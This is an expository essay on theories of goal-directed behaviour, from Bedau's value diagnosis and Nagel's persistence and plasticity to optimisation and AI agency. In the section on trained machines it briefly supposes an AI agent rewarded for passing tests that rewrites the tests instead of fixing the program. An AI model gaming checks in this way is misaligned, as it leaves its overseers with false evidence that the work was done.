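# Goals and norms: from Bedau's account of goal-directed behaviour to theories of AI agency

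## What does it mean to say that a system has a goal?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that occurs for the sake of some outcome. A bird searches a tree in order to find food; a driver turns left in order to get home. Philosophers have argued about such "in order to" explanations since Plato and Aristotle, and the study of ends, goals and functions is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end. Machines changed the argument in the 1940s. As Tugby recounts in *Teleology* (2024), it seemed natural to describe devices such as homing missiles in the same way as animals, and theorists hoped to find out what the two had in common. The main dispute since then has been whether an account of goal-directedness need only describe how a system works and what it does, or must also mention something normative, such as a benefit or a standard of success.

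Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) opens with two cases that people easily tell apart. A woodpecker hunting for grubs is goal-directed, while a pendulum coming to rest is not. The difference is surprisingly hard to explain, because both tend toward a particular end state and can reach it from many starting points. If the pendulum is pushed, it swings back to the bottom of its arc, and if the woodpecker is driven off one tree, it goes to work on another.

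Other cases are harder to classify. A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature. In older models, a strip of two metals bends as the air cools and closes the circuit that turns on the heating. The thermostat has no mind, and engineers built it to suit the people in the room. A bacterium swims toward water with more oxygen. Few people would say it has a mind either, but no engineer built it, and its own survival is at stake. An AI agent asked to repair a faulty computer program reads the code, edits it, runs the program, and edits again if the fault persists. Engineers built the agent, but an automated training process produced the rule by which it picks its next step, and the engineers may not know what that rule is.

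Theories of goal-directedness start from judgements about cases like these, and those judgements are open to doubt. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, observes that the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who disagreed about nearly everything else on this subject, both assumed that they already knew which processes were goal-directed. Their examples ranged from the growth of an embryo to the workings of engines and the writing of an article. Okasha suggests that these processes may have nothing in common except that each reminds human observers of someone pursuing an aim. Still, the contrast between the woodpecker and the pendulum is about as firm as such contrasts get, and defenders of a theory that cannot draw it need to explain why.

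### Goals, functions and purposes

Beckner's *Function and Teleology* (1976) gives model sentences for three notions that writers on the subject tend to conflate: the function of the heart is to pump blood; the goal of the rat is to reach the food at the end of the maze; and Jones intends to retire early by working hard.

A function is what a part is for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), philosophers commonly require a theory of function to distinguish functions from accidental benefits (noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for) and to allow for malfunction, where a part has a function but performs it badly.

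A goal is what a system's behaviour is for. Okasha notes that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity or a process. Tugby makes a similar point about coat pegs, which perform a function for people with coats but are too simple to pursue anything. The notions of function and goal both apply to a thermostat, but at different levels. The metal strip's function is to gauge temperature, while the whole device has, or seems to have, the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees.

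When a piece of behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two are usually the same. Attracting mates, for example, is both the goal and the function of a bird's courtship dance. But the two can differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of the day. He took their goal to be constant light and the function of the behaviour to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha argues that the advantage is more likely something such as escape from predators, but still accepts that the goal and function differ. The plankton follow light as a cue, but the movement evolved because of a benefit that merely accompanies light.

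Conscious purpose, the third of Beckner's notions, also requires a mental representation of the outcome and action because of that representation. Students of animal behaviour often reserve the phrase "goal-directed" for such cases. An insect flying toward a lamp does not qualify in this sense, though it would for Mayr or Nagel. Appearances are a poor guide to whether an animal has such a representation. Hunting *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles, losing sight of their prey on the way, and seem to plan the route in advance. But experiments that Okasha describes suggest that they follow a simple rule of thumb, in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in the spider's view determines which way it moves next. This rule explains the detours without a plan, but it leaves open whether they occur for the sake of reaching the prey, which is the broader kind of question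 Bedau asks.

The phrase "has a goal" can mislead. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) object that writers treat "goal-directed" and "having a goal" as synonyms, although the second phrase suggests that something inside the system, such as a stored target or a desire, explains its behaviour. Whether such a thing exists is a question for research. A bird might build its nest by following a few fixed rules or by using memory and learning, and a definition that required one mechanism would prejudge the answer. In a weaker sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour is goal-directed, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour.

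### Failure needs a standard

A system can have a goal and fail to reach it. A salmon may return to the stream where it hatched and find it dry, but a theory still has to allow that the stream was the goal of its journey, as Okasha says. Barandiaran and Rama make the general point in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that describing a system in terms of goals presupposes that it might not achieve them. By contrast, when a planet strays from its predicted path, the prediction was wrong. Planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature, as Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde remark in *Defining Agency* (2009), whereas an agent's interactions with its surroundings can go well or badly.

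Judging that a system has failed requires a standard as well as the facts about what happens. Consider a thermostat whose dial is set to 20 degrees but whose damaged strip keeps the room at 27, and brings it back to 27 after someone has opened a window. If a system's goal were whatever state it tends to settle into, this thermostat's goal would be 27 degrees and nothing would be wrong with it. Bedau objects in passing that such an account would assign defective systems the wrong goal. Anyone who wants to say that the thermostat is failing has to get the figure of 20 degrees from something other than its present behaviour. It might come from the position of the dial, the engineers' intentions, or the comfort of the people in the room.

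The same structure appears well below the level of whole animals. Hill and colleagues discuss blood clotting. A clot can form where it should not and block an artery, or fail to form where it should. Clotting can also start too late or stop too early. Each of these descriptions compares what the blood did with what the situation required.

A norm, in the sense used here, is a non-arbitrary standard by which something counts as success or failure, better or worse. The standard must be non-arbitrary because an onlooker could otherwise choose one for any system. If somebody decides to grade pendulums, for example, then one that rusts and stops halfway down its arc has failed by that person's standard. Theories of goal-directedness disagree about what could make a standard non-arbitrary, and about whether facts about a system's mechanism alone might be enough. Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm"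 and "goal" interchangeably for the simplest agents. That may do no harm in their own argument, but it would settle Bedau's question by definition, so it is better to keep the two words apart.

"Normative" covers more than standards, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Value Theory* (2008) distinguishes several uses of the word "good". Calling something a good knife, or Jack a good thief, grades it or him against a standard for that kind of thing. Saying that lettuce is better for you than Oreos reports a benefit to someone. Saying that it is good that you came calls a state of affairs good without qualification. Consequentialists tie this last use to obligation, since they hold that people ought to do whatever would be best. Meeting a standard need not bring a benefit or fulfil an obligation. Jack may meet every standard of thieving and still end up in prison, no better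 off for his skill, and nobody has a duty to steal well.

The dispute about goals is not about obligation. In Bedau's example, water is good for a plant without being right, just or fair. It makes the plant better off, though the plant presumably has no attitude to water. Hill and colleagues likewise treat success and failure as integral to goal-directedness while denying any conceptual tie to intention, consciousness, value judgements or obligations.

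That leaves standards and benefits, which differ. When a homing missile misses, it seems to fail to meet a standard, but it is hard to see how hitting its target would benefit the missile. Someone could therefore accept that goals involve standards and still reject Bedau's stronger proposal that what the pendulum lacks is at least partly a benefit to someone or something.

### What "without norms or designers" can mean

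Many theorists, especially in AI research, would like a definition of goal-directedness that does not rely on norms or designers. This requirement is ambiguous, and an account can satisfy it on one reading but not on another.

On the most modest reading, the definition of a goal-directed system contains no evaluative words such as "good", "proper", "should" or "correct". Nagel's definition, as Tugby reconstructs it, is an example. Roughly, a system is directed toward a state if its parts compensate for disturbances so that the system keeps or regains that state.

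A more demanding reading requires that the definition imply no standard of success, whatever words it uses. Suppose someone defines a thermostat's goal as the temperature that its dial represents. This definition contains no evaluative word, but the word "represents" implies a standard, so anyone who accepts the definition can say that the device with the damaged strip is getting things wrong. Whether this is a defect depends on what one wanted from the definition. A definition that implied no standard would have to explain failure in some other way or deny that it is really failure.

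On the remaining reading, a definition passes the test if it does not mention who or what made the system, whether that was a person, evolution or a training run. A theory that ties goals to natural selection fails even though it names no designer, because two physically identical organisms could differ in their goals if they differed in their pasts. The system itself may still have a maker. Tugby points out that a homing missile depends causally on the people who programmed and launched it, but that its goal-directedness can still lie in how it now behaves. Barandiaran and colleagues are more sceptical about machines. They hold that most robots count as agents only because an observer or designer supplies the criteria by which the robot performs well, much as people who cut things supply the standard for knives.

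Bedau's proposal fails the first two tests because it uses evaluative language and implies a standard, but it need not mention a maker. An account can therefore satisfy one of these readings without satisfying the others.

### Goals in trained machines

A few terms from machine learning let us ask the same questions about AI systems. A policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that links what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat has a simple policy, which is to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off above. In a modern AI system, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of values that a training procedure adjusts.

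In supervised learning the procedure works from examples that come with the right answer. The network produces an answer, the procedure measures the error, and it shifts the values slightly so as to reduce that error. Language models begin in much this way, by learning to predict the next fragment of a text, with the text itself supplying the answer. Reinforcement learning has no answer sheet. The system acts, and the procedure scores the results with a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy so that courses of action with more reward become more likely. The quantity it tries to raise is typically the expected value of

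r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it chooses actions and sees their results. The model writes out a command, a surrounding program executes it, and the output goes back to the model as further text.

An agent's goal can't be inferred from its reward alone. The reward is a number that the training procedure uses to change the policy, and after training the policy usually runs without it. What the policy then tends to bring about may differ from what was rewarded, just as the plankton's behaviour follows something other than what selection favoured. Suppose a training run gives reward whenever a faulty program passes its tests. It might produce an agent that repairs programs, or one that rewrites the tests. The second agent does well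 by the measure of the reward but badly by the measure its designers had in mind. The theories disagree about whether there is a further standard that belongs to the agent.

Whether an AI system has a goal of its own matters for assigning responsibility and for detecting unintended goals. If the goals of an AI system always belong to people, as the philosopher Elena Popa has argued, then the agent that rewrites tests is a malfunctioning tool, which the law has long experience with. If the agent has a goal of its own, its makers may be just as responsible, but for releasing something whose aims they did not choose. Engineers who want to find out whether a system has picked up a goal that nobody intended cannot define goals by the designers' intentions, because that definition rules out unintended goals. They also cannot count every stable tendency as a goal, because that definition would include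 the pendulum's.

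## Can goal-directed behaviour be defined by how a system recovers from disturbance?

The modern attempt to define goals by the correction of error came out of a wartime engineering project. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and a target.

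Together with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow turned this idea into a general classification. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for what it does, whereas the motion of a thrown stone is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed toward a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that depends on negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on.

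A target-seeking torpedo passes all three tests. A clock does not, even though it was designed for a purpose, because its hands do not move toward a final condition. A snake striking at a frog is purposeful but not teleological in this sense, because the strike ends before the snake can use what it sees to adjust it.

A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl counts as passive on this scheme, because all its energy comes from whoever lifted or pushed it. But the energy criterion classifies some cases oddly. Rosenblueth and colleagues also list the soaring flight of a bird as passive, though a buzzard may well be soaring to find prey. The Sun, meanwhile, supplies its own energy and regulates itself. If fusion in the core speeds up, the core expands and cools, which slows fusion down again. Yet nobody supposes that the Sun has the goal of keeping its core at 15 million degrees.

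### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Ernest Nagel gave the idea its best-known form in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in two lectures of 1977. He defended what Bedau calls the systems approach, the view that goal-directedness depends only on a system's causal organisation and behaviour, so even a system that came together by accident could be goal-directed. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) defines the approach's two central terms. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, in ways that keep it on course for the outcome.

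Nagel's main example, which Bedau adopts, is the concentration of water in a mammal's blood, which is normally about 90%. When the animal drinks, the concentration rises, the kidneys remove water from the blood faster, and the muscles release less water into it. When the animal sweats, the kidneys remove less water and the muscles release more. Unless something breaks down, these changes keep the concentration near 90%. The system is plastic because it can return to that level from above or below, and persistent because the size of the correction matches the size of the disturbance.

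A marble in a bowl passes the same tests, because it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and rolls back if someone flicks it. A damped pendulum in gusts of wind passes them too. The equilibrium problem is the difficulty of finding a condition that excludes such cases. Nagel conceded that persistence and plasticity occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

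The likeness can be exact. For small displacements x from the bottom of the bowl, the marble roughly obeys

x″ = −kx − cx′

where x′ is its speed, x″ its acceleration, −kx the pull back toward the bottom and −cx′ the friction. An engineer who wants a motor to hold a camera level may program it to push back in proportion to the tilt and to the speed of tilting. The tilt then obeys the same equation, and someone who saw only the numbers could not tell the camera mount from the marble.

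### Bedau's six conditions

The obvious reply is that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals. A later section covers another reply, that goals depend on human interest. Nagel tried to capture the idea of simplicity by requiring a goal-directed system to have independent variables, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. He did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau considers the candidates, along with two later proposals, as conditions S1 to S6. He concludes that S1, S2, S5 and S6 are too broad, S4 is too narrow, and S3 is both.

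S1 requires at least two independent variables of any kind, which excludes an ideal pendulum. But if the bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature, the pendulum's behaviour depends on both gravity and temperature. Or if the whole pendulum hangs from a drifting balloon, air pressure changes its altitude, which slightly changes the pull of gravity. Neither alteration gives the pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums are subject to variations in length, mass or air resistance that are unrelated to gravity, so S1 excludes little besides idealised systems.

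S2 asks for two independent restoring forces. Temperature does not pull the bob back, so the rubber pendulum fails, while the kidneys and muscles pass because each does part of the restoring. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob with a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism now pull the bob toward the same resting place independently of each other, and it is still just a pendulum. (If the magnet runs off a battery, the pendulum also supplies some of its own energy, so the 1943 test for active behaviour would not obviously exclude it either.)

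S3 adds that the restoring forces must be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and magnetism do not work together, but Bedau points out that it also excludes the kidneys and muscles. Each responds only to the concentration of water in the blood, and neither responds to the other. This objection depends on Nagel's simplified physiology. In a real mammal, the brain monitors the blood and adjusts both thirst and the kidneys, which looks a good deal like coordination. Bedau also objects that some complex equilibrium systems satisfy S3 without having goals. That objection does not depend on Nagel's physiology, but he argues for it in a different paper.

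S4 requires whatever disturbs the system to be independent of whatever restores it. Every pendulum considered so far fails this test, because gravity pulls the bob back harder the further someone pushes it. But almost everything else fails it too, including an animal's kidneys, which work harder because the animal drank more. A system whose corrections bore no relation to its disturbances would not be persistent, so S4 excludes genuine cases of goal-directed behaviour because of the feature that was supposed to identify them.

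In 1977 Nagel answered by exempting any match between disturbance and correction that the system itself brings about (S5). His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the supply of steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the weights, so the construction of the machine ties the two together, not a law of nature. Bedau replies that the shape of the bowl plays the same part for the marble, since nothing would balance a push if the bowl were shattered or its sides sliced off.

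A defender could still reply that the unhitched governor is still a device whose arms rise and fall, whereas breaking the bowl leaves no restoring mechanism. Perhaps, then, a goal-directed system needs a separable part that does the correcting. Bedau does not consider this version, but it would probably face similar counterexamples, since a magnet that draws a steel bob back into place is also a separable part.

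S6, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal connection between disturbance and correction not be simple and direct. The connection is plausibly simple in the marble, and plausibly not in a guided missile or a woodpecker. Bedau responds with an absurd machine. A pendulum with a rubber band and a steel bob hangs from a balloon above an electromagnet, and the whole thing hangs from the bob of another pendulum. He seals the apparatus in a gravity-free chamber, powers the magnet from a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature depend on how many vehicles are crossing the Golden Gate Bridge. The causal connection is now indirect and complicated, but the apparatus has no more of a goal than the pendulum he started with.

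The systems approach also has trouble with goals that a system never reaches. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Its behaviour fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but also that it is after a bird. A natural remedy is to say that the cat would have pursued a mouse if one had appeared. Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this remedy either meet counterexamples or become vacuous. The remedy would not solve the equilibrium problem in any case, since the marble would also have rolled back if someone had pushed it. Okasha concludes from these difficulties that the systems approach has probably failed, fundamentally because a system's behaviour leaves open which goal, if any, it has.

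### Degrees of goal-directedness

Perhaps the search for an exact condition was premature. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, put it on hold and measure persistence and plasticity instead. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

where N is the number of moves something makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. Random wandering scores about 0 and a beeline scores 1. For plasticity they plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a straight line, and take

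Q = 1/S

where S is the slope of the line. Something that always goes straight to the goal travels exactly as far as it has to, which gives a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra step of distance adds several steps of travel, the plasticity is lower.

Lee and McShea applied the formulas to *E. coli* bacteria swimming in a channel toward a higher concentration of an attractive chemical. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves went the right way. That is about 52%, compared with 50% by chance, so persistence was only 0.045, and most of the channel gave similar values. Plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on which line across the channel they treated as the goal. In a second demonstration, a person used one finger to search forty times for a heat source under a metal plate. Within four grid steps of the source, the person's persistence was between 0.39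 and 0.48, but plasticity over the whole search was 0.18. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the two species on such different tasks. They infer that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

Being able to ask whether a tired animal is less persistent than a rested one is a real advance. But the formulas were never meant to settle which systems have goals, and whoever uses them has to know beforehand where the goal is. If the bowl is filled with syrup, for example, the marble slides straight to the bottom from wherever it is released. Every move is a good one and every path is as short as possible, so P and Q both equal 1, and the marble scores higher than the bacterium and the person. Lee and McShea leave open the possibility that a threshold on such scales will one day distinguish the goal-directed systems, but any minimum score that included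 *E. coli* would also include the marble.

McShea also proposes that goal-directed systems are steered by a field, which is something larger that surrounds them. The chemical gradient steers a swimming bacterium, and the sound spreading out from a ship steers a homing torpedo. Natural selection explains why bacteria can find food, but it does not steer a bacterium while it swims. Because the field extends to wherever the bacterium or torpedo is likely to stray, the field can redirect them from there, which accounts for persistence and plasticity without any influence from the future. The guided system also needs some freedom to wander, or there would be no errors to correct.

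This is a plausible account of what many goal-directed systems have in common, and it answers a question about mechanism that a history of selection leaves open. It also seems to fit the marble, since the bowl is larger than the marble, surrounds it, and redirects it from any point on the bowl's surface. McShea does not count everything that a larger whole directs as teleological. He would exclude a helium atom, even though it drifts, on average, with the balloon that contains it. He thinks teleological systems have a delicate balance between direction and freedom. It is hard to see how that balance separates the marble from the torpedo, which a pod of noisy whales lures off course in Lee and McShea's example.

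A bolder response is to accept that the marble is goal-directed to a minimal degree. A graded concept can apply to nearly everything and still be useful, as temperature does, so Nagel's objection that such a concept would be superfluous does not follow. The verdict is also less strange than it sounds. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalls that people before Newton regarded falling bodies as goal-directed, moving towards their natural places. Nagel also leaves open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis. The bolder response does need a scale that places the marble near the bottom, so it cannot use one that ranks a marble in syrup above a human being.

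### Optimising systems

Flint (2020) wrote *The ground of optimization* for AI safety researchers, who often speak of "optimisation" without defining it. He defines an optimising system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

One of his examples is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

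x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

which moves the guess downhill on the curve (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, the following steps bring it back toward 1.414. Most computer code would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. A team of builders has the same property on a larger scale, since if someone takes down a wall overnight, they put it up again in the morning.

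Flint accepts that, under this definition, a ball and the valley it sits in together form an optimising system, though a weak one. The definition still excludes many things. If someone moves one of the balls rolling around a billiard table, they all come to rest in different positions than they otherwise would have. A satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. A capped bottle keeps water in, but does not bring back a molecule that escapes.

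The ball ranks low because Flint considers how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb as well as how large they are. The ball recovers from a change of position or speed, but not from a barrier in its path or from being reshaped into a cube. If a robot is added to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system can deal with barriers too. Flint's scale is better than one based on straight paths, though it does not reduce to a simple count. As Flint notes, the robot also brings new weaknesses, since one flipped bit in its memory might disable it or make it push the ball to the top of the valley. Someone has to decide how to weigh the barriers the robot can overcome against the bit flips that could make it fail.

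Flint treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimising systems. The narrower class includes the robot but not a tree, even though a tree can regrow from a stump. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, describes the formal definition of an optimising system as unsettled. Dovetail similarly distinguishes agents, which are "trying" to make changes, from other optimising systems, such as a ball rolling into a valley. The marble therefore counts as an optimising system by design, and the equilibrium problem becomes the question of what "trying" adds.

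Flint suggests one feature that Bedau's list lacks, retargetability. A tiny change to the robot's memory would give it a different destination for the ball, whereas no tiny change will make the ball roll somewhere else. But it is easy to construct a counterexample in Bedau's manner. If a pendulum with a steel bob has an electromagnet on either side and a switch that turns on one or the other, a light touch on the switch changes where the pendulum comes to rest. This makes the pendulum retargetable, but no more goal-directed than before. Another proposal, that an agent must adapt when the consequences of its actions change, sets a stricter condition and needs separate treatment.

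### What the counterexamples prove

Bedau concludes that a system's intrinsic causal dynamics do not determine whether its behaviour is goal-directed. The failure of six proposed conditions does not establish this, because a seventh might succeed. He mentions in a note that another of his papers contains a general argument against any such condition, but here he argues case by case. Adding a magnet, a rubber band or a waterfall to a pendulum does not give it a goal. This is good evidence that added complexity alone is not enough, but it leaves open whether some particular arrangement of parts would be. Similarly, adding random components to a pile of steel and wire will not produce a torpedo, although the right components in the right arrangement will.

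No definition that mentions only behaviour can count the motorised camera mount as goal-directed without also counting the marble, because the two obey the same equation and so recover from the same disturbances in the same way. This applies to S1 to S6 and to any behavioural condition that has yet to be proposed. A defender of such a definition could deny that the mount is goal-directed, but would then have to exclude the simplest feedback devices, which were the cases that inspired the theory.

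Conditions on a system's internal workings are harder to dismiss. The camera mount contains a sensor and a stored value for "level", and the marble contains neither. Lee and McShea read Nagel as excluding the ball in the bowl on roughly these grounds, because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. Bedau asserts in a note that definitions based on internal structure, such as feedback loops, face analogous objections, but does not work them out. Okasha thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything objective in common, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. He doubts whether this covers the growth of an embryo, but it would at least exclude the marble.

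But representation implies a standard of correctness, as in the case of the thermostat with the damaged strip. An account that uses representation to exclude the marble may therefore depend on such a standard, which the systems approach was meant to avoid. To find what the systems approach is missing, Bedau looks instead at whether the behaviour benefits anyone or anything.

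## Must a goal be good for someone?

According to Bedau, pendulums and marbles lack goals because nothing benefits from what they do. On this "value diagnosis", a system that keeps returning to some state is not goal-directed if this is of no value to anyone or anything. Bedau first supports the diagnosis by comparing examples. Someone may happen to benefit when a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl or water runs downhill, but this isn't necessary. By contrast, the woodpecker's search feeds the woodpecker, temperature regulation keeps a mammal alive, and a steam engine's governor serves the engine's users. As the steam engine shows, the beneficiary can be something other than the system that has the goal.

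Bedau claims only that value is at least part of what equilibrium systems lack, not that a benefit is enough for a goal. In a note, Bedau weakens the claim further by allowing that a goal-directed system need not do any good, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended that it would. This means that some goals benefit nobody. If a farmer builds a machine to bring rain and it never works, for example, the farmer's hopes for it can take the place of a benefit.

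### The marble as an organ and as an instrument

A pattern in examples might have many explanations, so Bedau also tries a thought experiment. He takes the marble and bowl, varies whether they benefit anything, and asks whether a goal appears.

In one version, a creature has a marble-like object inside a bowl-like organ, and keeps its balance as long as the object stays at the bottom. (Many crustaceans and jellyfish have a similar organ, a small chamber in which a mineral grain presses on sensory hairs.) In the other version, people put a marble and bowl on a surface to measure its stability. In both versions, the marble and bowl now have a function and belong to a goal-directed system, either the creature's sense of balance or the people making the measurement. Since the marble still rolls just as it did before, Bedau infers that the benefit has made at least part of the difference.

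But the marble is now part of a larger system. The organ is useful only if something in the creature registers where the marble is and moves the limbs accordingly, and the instrument is useful only if somebody reads it. A defender of the systems approach could say that these additions introduce the goal. Bedau anticipates this objection and replies that a benefit requires a beneficiary, so we should expect a larger system, but that a larger system is not enough by itself. A solar system with many planets, moons and comets might contain a simple equilibrium system without either system having a goal.

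This shows that complicated surroundings are not enough. It does not rule out the more specific proposal that the surroundings must use the marble's position to correct something's posture. Deciding between that proposal and Bedau's requires a case that keeps the correcting machinery but removes the benefit. One such case is a robot with the same marble, wiring and limbs as the creature, abandoned in a desert where its staying upright does nobody any good. If the robot still shifts its weight in order to stay upright, the original example depended on the machinery rather than the benefit. Bedau does not discuss such a case, and people may well disagree about it.

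It is also unclear how goal-directed the marble's behaviour has become. Bedau says that the organ and the instrument have functions and are at least parts of goal-directed systems, and that the marble's behaviour has a goal-directed quality because it contributes to the goals of those systems. So the example is good evidence that a benefit can help give a part its function. It is weaker evidence that benefits give the whole creature its goals, because Bedau assumes that the creature already has the goal of keeping its balance.

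### Having a good of one's own

In Bedau's sense, X is good for Y, roughly, if X promotes Y's interests or is part of them. Y must have interests, or a good of its own, and that good must not depend on how much any third party values Y.

Water is good for a plant because it helps the plant survive and flourish, which the plant has an interest in doing whether or not anyone cares about it. Bedau contrasts the plant with the vortex in a draining bathtub. The vortex also needs a continual supply of water, but the water is not good for it, because a vortex cannot be better or worse off. "Good for" therefore means more than "helps to keep in existence".

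Bedau does not explain why plants have interests and vortices do not. He suggests that people, other animals and even plants have them, that sticks, stones, specks of dust and solar systems do not, and that explaining why would require a theory of value. Nguyen defends a similar position in *A Functional Naturalism* and argues that this gap is not serious. He says we can understand biological functions in terms of what is good for an organism without first agreeing on what makes it good. That seems right for hearts and woodpeckers, where people largely agree about the interests. It is less satisfactory for a robot, where disagreement about its goals may become disagreement about its interests.

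Some philosophers would object that nature contains no value for goals to depend on. Bedau quotes the environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott, who held that observers project value onto the world through their feelings, so good and evil would disappear if all consciousness did. If goals involve value, then goals seem to be projections too.

Bedau's most persuasive answer is that he does not mean moral value. Drought makes a plant less healthy, and a botanist can discover this by examining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has accordingly listed views based on what is good for an organism among the naturalistic accounts of teleology. Bedau also points out that philosophers dispute the distinction between facts and values, which makes it a poor basis for rejecting a theory.

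Bedau adds that his theory only links goals to value, so people can regard goals as projections or as objective, depending on which they think value is. This is harder to reconcile with his argument against the suggestion that a system has a goal only if humans take an interest in it. He rejects that suggestion partly because goal-directed systems would then depend on the existence of humans, but his own theory has much the same consequence if value is a projection. He can keep his objection only if the interests of woodpeckers and plants are fairly objective.

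Another worry is that the account is circular. A long tradition, perhaps beginning with Aristotle, explains a thing's good by its natural end, so that what is good for an acorn is whatever helps it become an oak. If we also explain ends by goods, we may have explained neither. Bedau replies that his theory does not require this view of value, and that the two might be compatible without circularity, depending on the details. Even if they were circular, he says, the two theories together could still be informative, since people can understand what a goal is without noticing that it involves value.

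For unfamiliar cases, however, the value diagnosis needs an account of interests that does not depend on goals. If a machine has interests only if it has goals, then asking about its interests won't help an engineer who doesn't know whether it has goals.

### When goodness explains the behaviour

In "Where's the Good in Teleology?", also from 1992, Bedau asks how value contributes to a teleological explanation. Allen, Bekoff and Lauder, in *Nature's Purposes*, summarise his answer as three grades. In the first grade, something has a good effect, perhaps by accident. In the second, it is there because it has that effect, and the effect is good. In the third, it is there because the effect is good.

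Fish have fins because fins helped their ancestors to swim, and swimming is good for fish. But natural selection preserved fins because fish with fins left more offspring, not because swimming is good for them. It would have preserved fins even if swimming had made the fish worse off in every other way. Similarly, if the small balls in a box all happen to be green, a sieve that lets only small balls through will collect green ones because of their size, not their colour. Natural selection therefore reaches only the second grade.

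The third grade requires what Bedau calls a telic mechanism, such as conscious anticipation of a good result. Suppose a woman digs a well because water would be good for her family. If she learned that the water was poisonous, she would stop digging. Whether the result is good, or at least whether she thinks it is, affects what she does.

The woodpecker's hunting, so far as it is instinctive, belongs in the same category as the fins. This is awkward for the value diagnosis. If a behaviour exists because its effect contributes to reproduction, and the effect's goodness makes no further difference, a critic can ask why the account should include goodness. Bedau thinks it must. He argues that selection alone does not produce functions, using the example of a lifeless world of evolving crystals. Allen and colleagues report that he regards values as real natural properties that science can investigate,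 though they doubt that many practising biologists will find this position attractive.

### Woodfield's calf

Andrew Woodfield had already made goodness central to his book *Teleology* (1976). As Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) explain in a review, he held that an organ's functions benefit the organism by promoting its natural ends, which are states or activities that are good for it in themselves. The heart's function is to circulate blood because circulation contributes to survival, which is good for a living thing. Stones have no function for the Earth because nothing can be good for the Earth.

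Woodfield then tried a similar account of goals, on which an animal's goal is something that it can reach in various ways and that benefits it. He gave this up because he could imagine a calf with a genetic abnormality that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Woodfield thought that sucking the tail is this calf's goal, even though it does the calf no good.

In Woodfield's final account, whether behaviour has a goal depends on the agent's internal states. Peter takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu if he takes it because he wants to be cured and believes that the antibiotic will help. This is so even though antibiotics don't work against flu, so useless behaviour can have a goal. Simpler creatures can have goals if they have internal states analogous to desires and beliefs. Woodfield was more doubtful about thermostats. He suspected that people project onto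 a thermostat the purpose of the person who built it to keep the temperature constant.

To bring functions and goals under one theory, Woodfield paraphrased "Peter wants to be cured" as "Peter believes that being cured is good". All teleological explanations could then express one idea, that something happens or exists because it leads to something good, or because someone believes it does.

Lowell Nissen, in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, argues that this unity is an illusion. Being good is different from appearing good, and Woodfield's theory needs both. The word "good" also changes meaning, from beneficial in the analysis of biological functions to desired in the analysis of purposes. The example of suicide given by Quilici Gonzales and colleagues illustrates the problem. A person who wants to die regards death as good in the sense of desired, but death cannot be good in the sense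 Woodfield uses for hearts, which is tied to survival and reproduction. Nissen thinks that replacing "good" with "desired" throughout would make the analysis of purposes incoherent, because wanting to be cured, for instance, would consist in believing that one wants to be cured. He also denies that all goals are desired.

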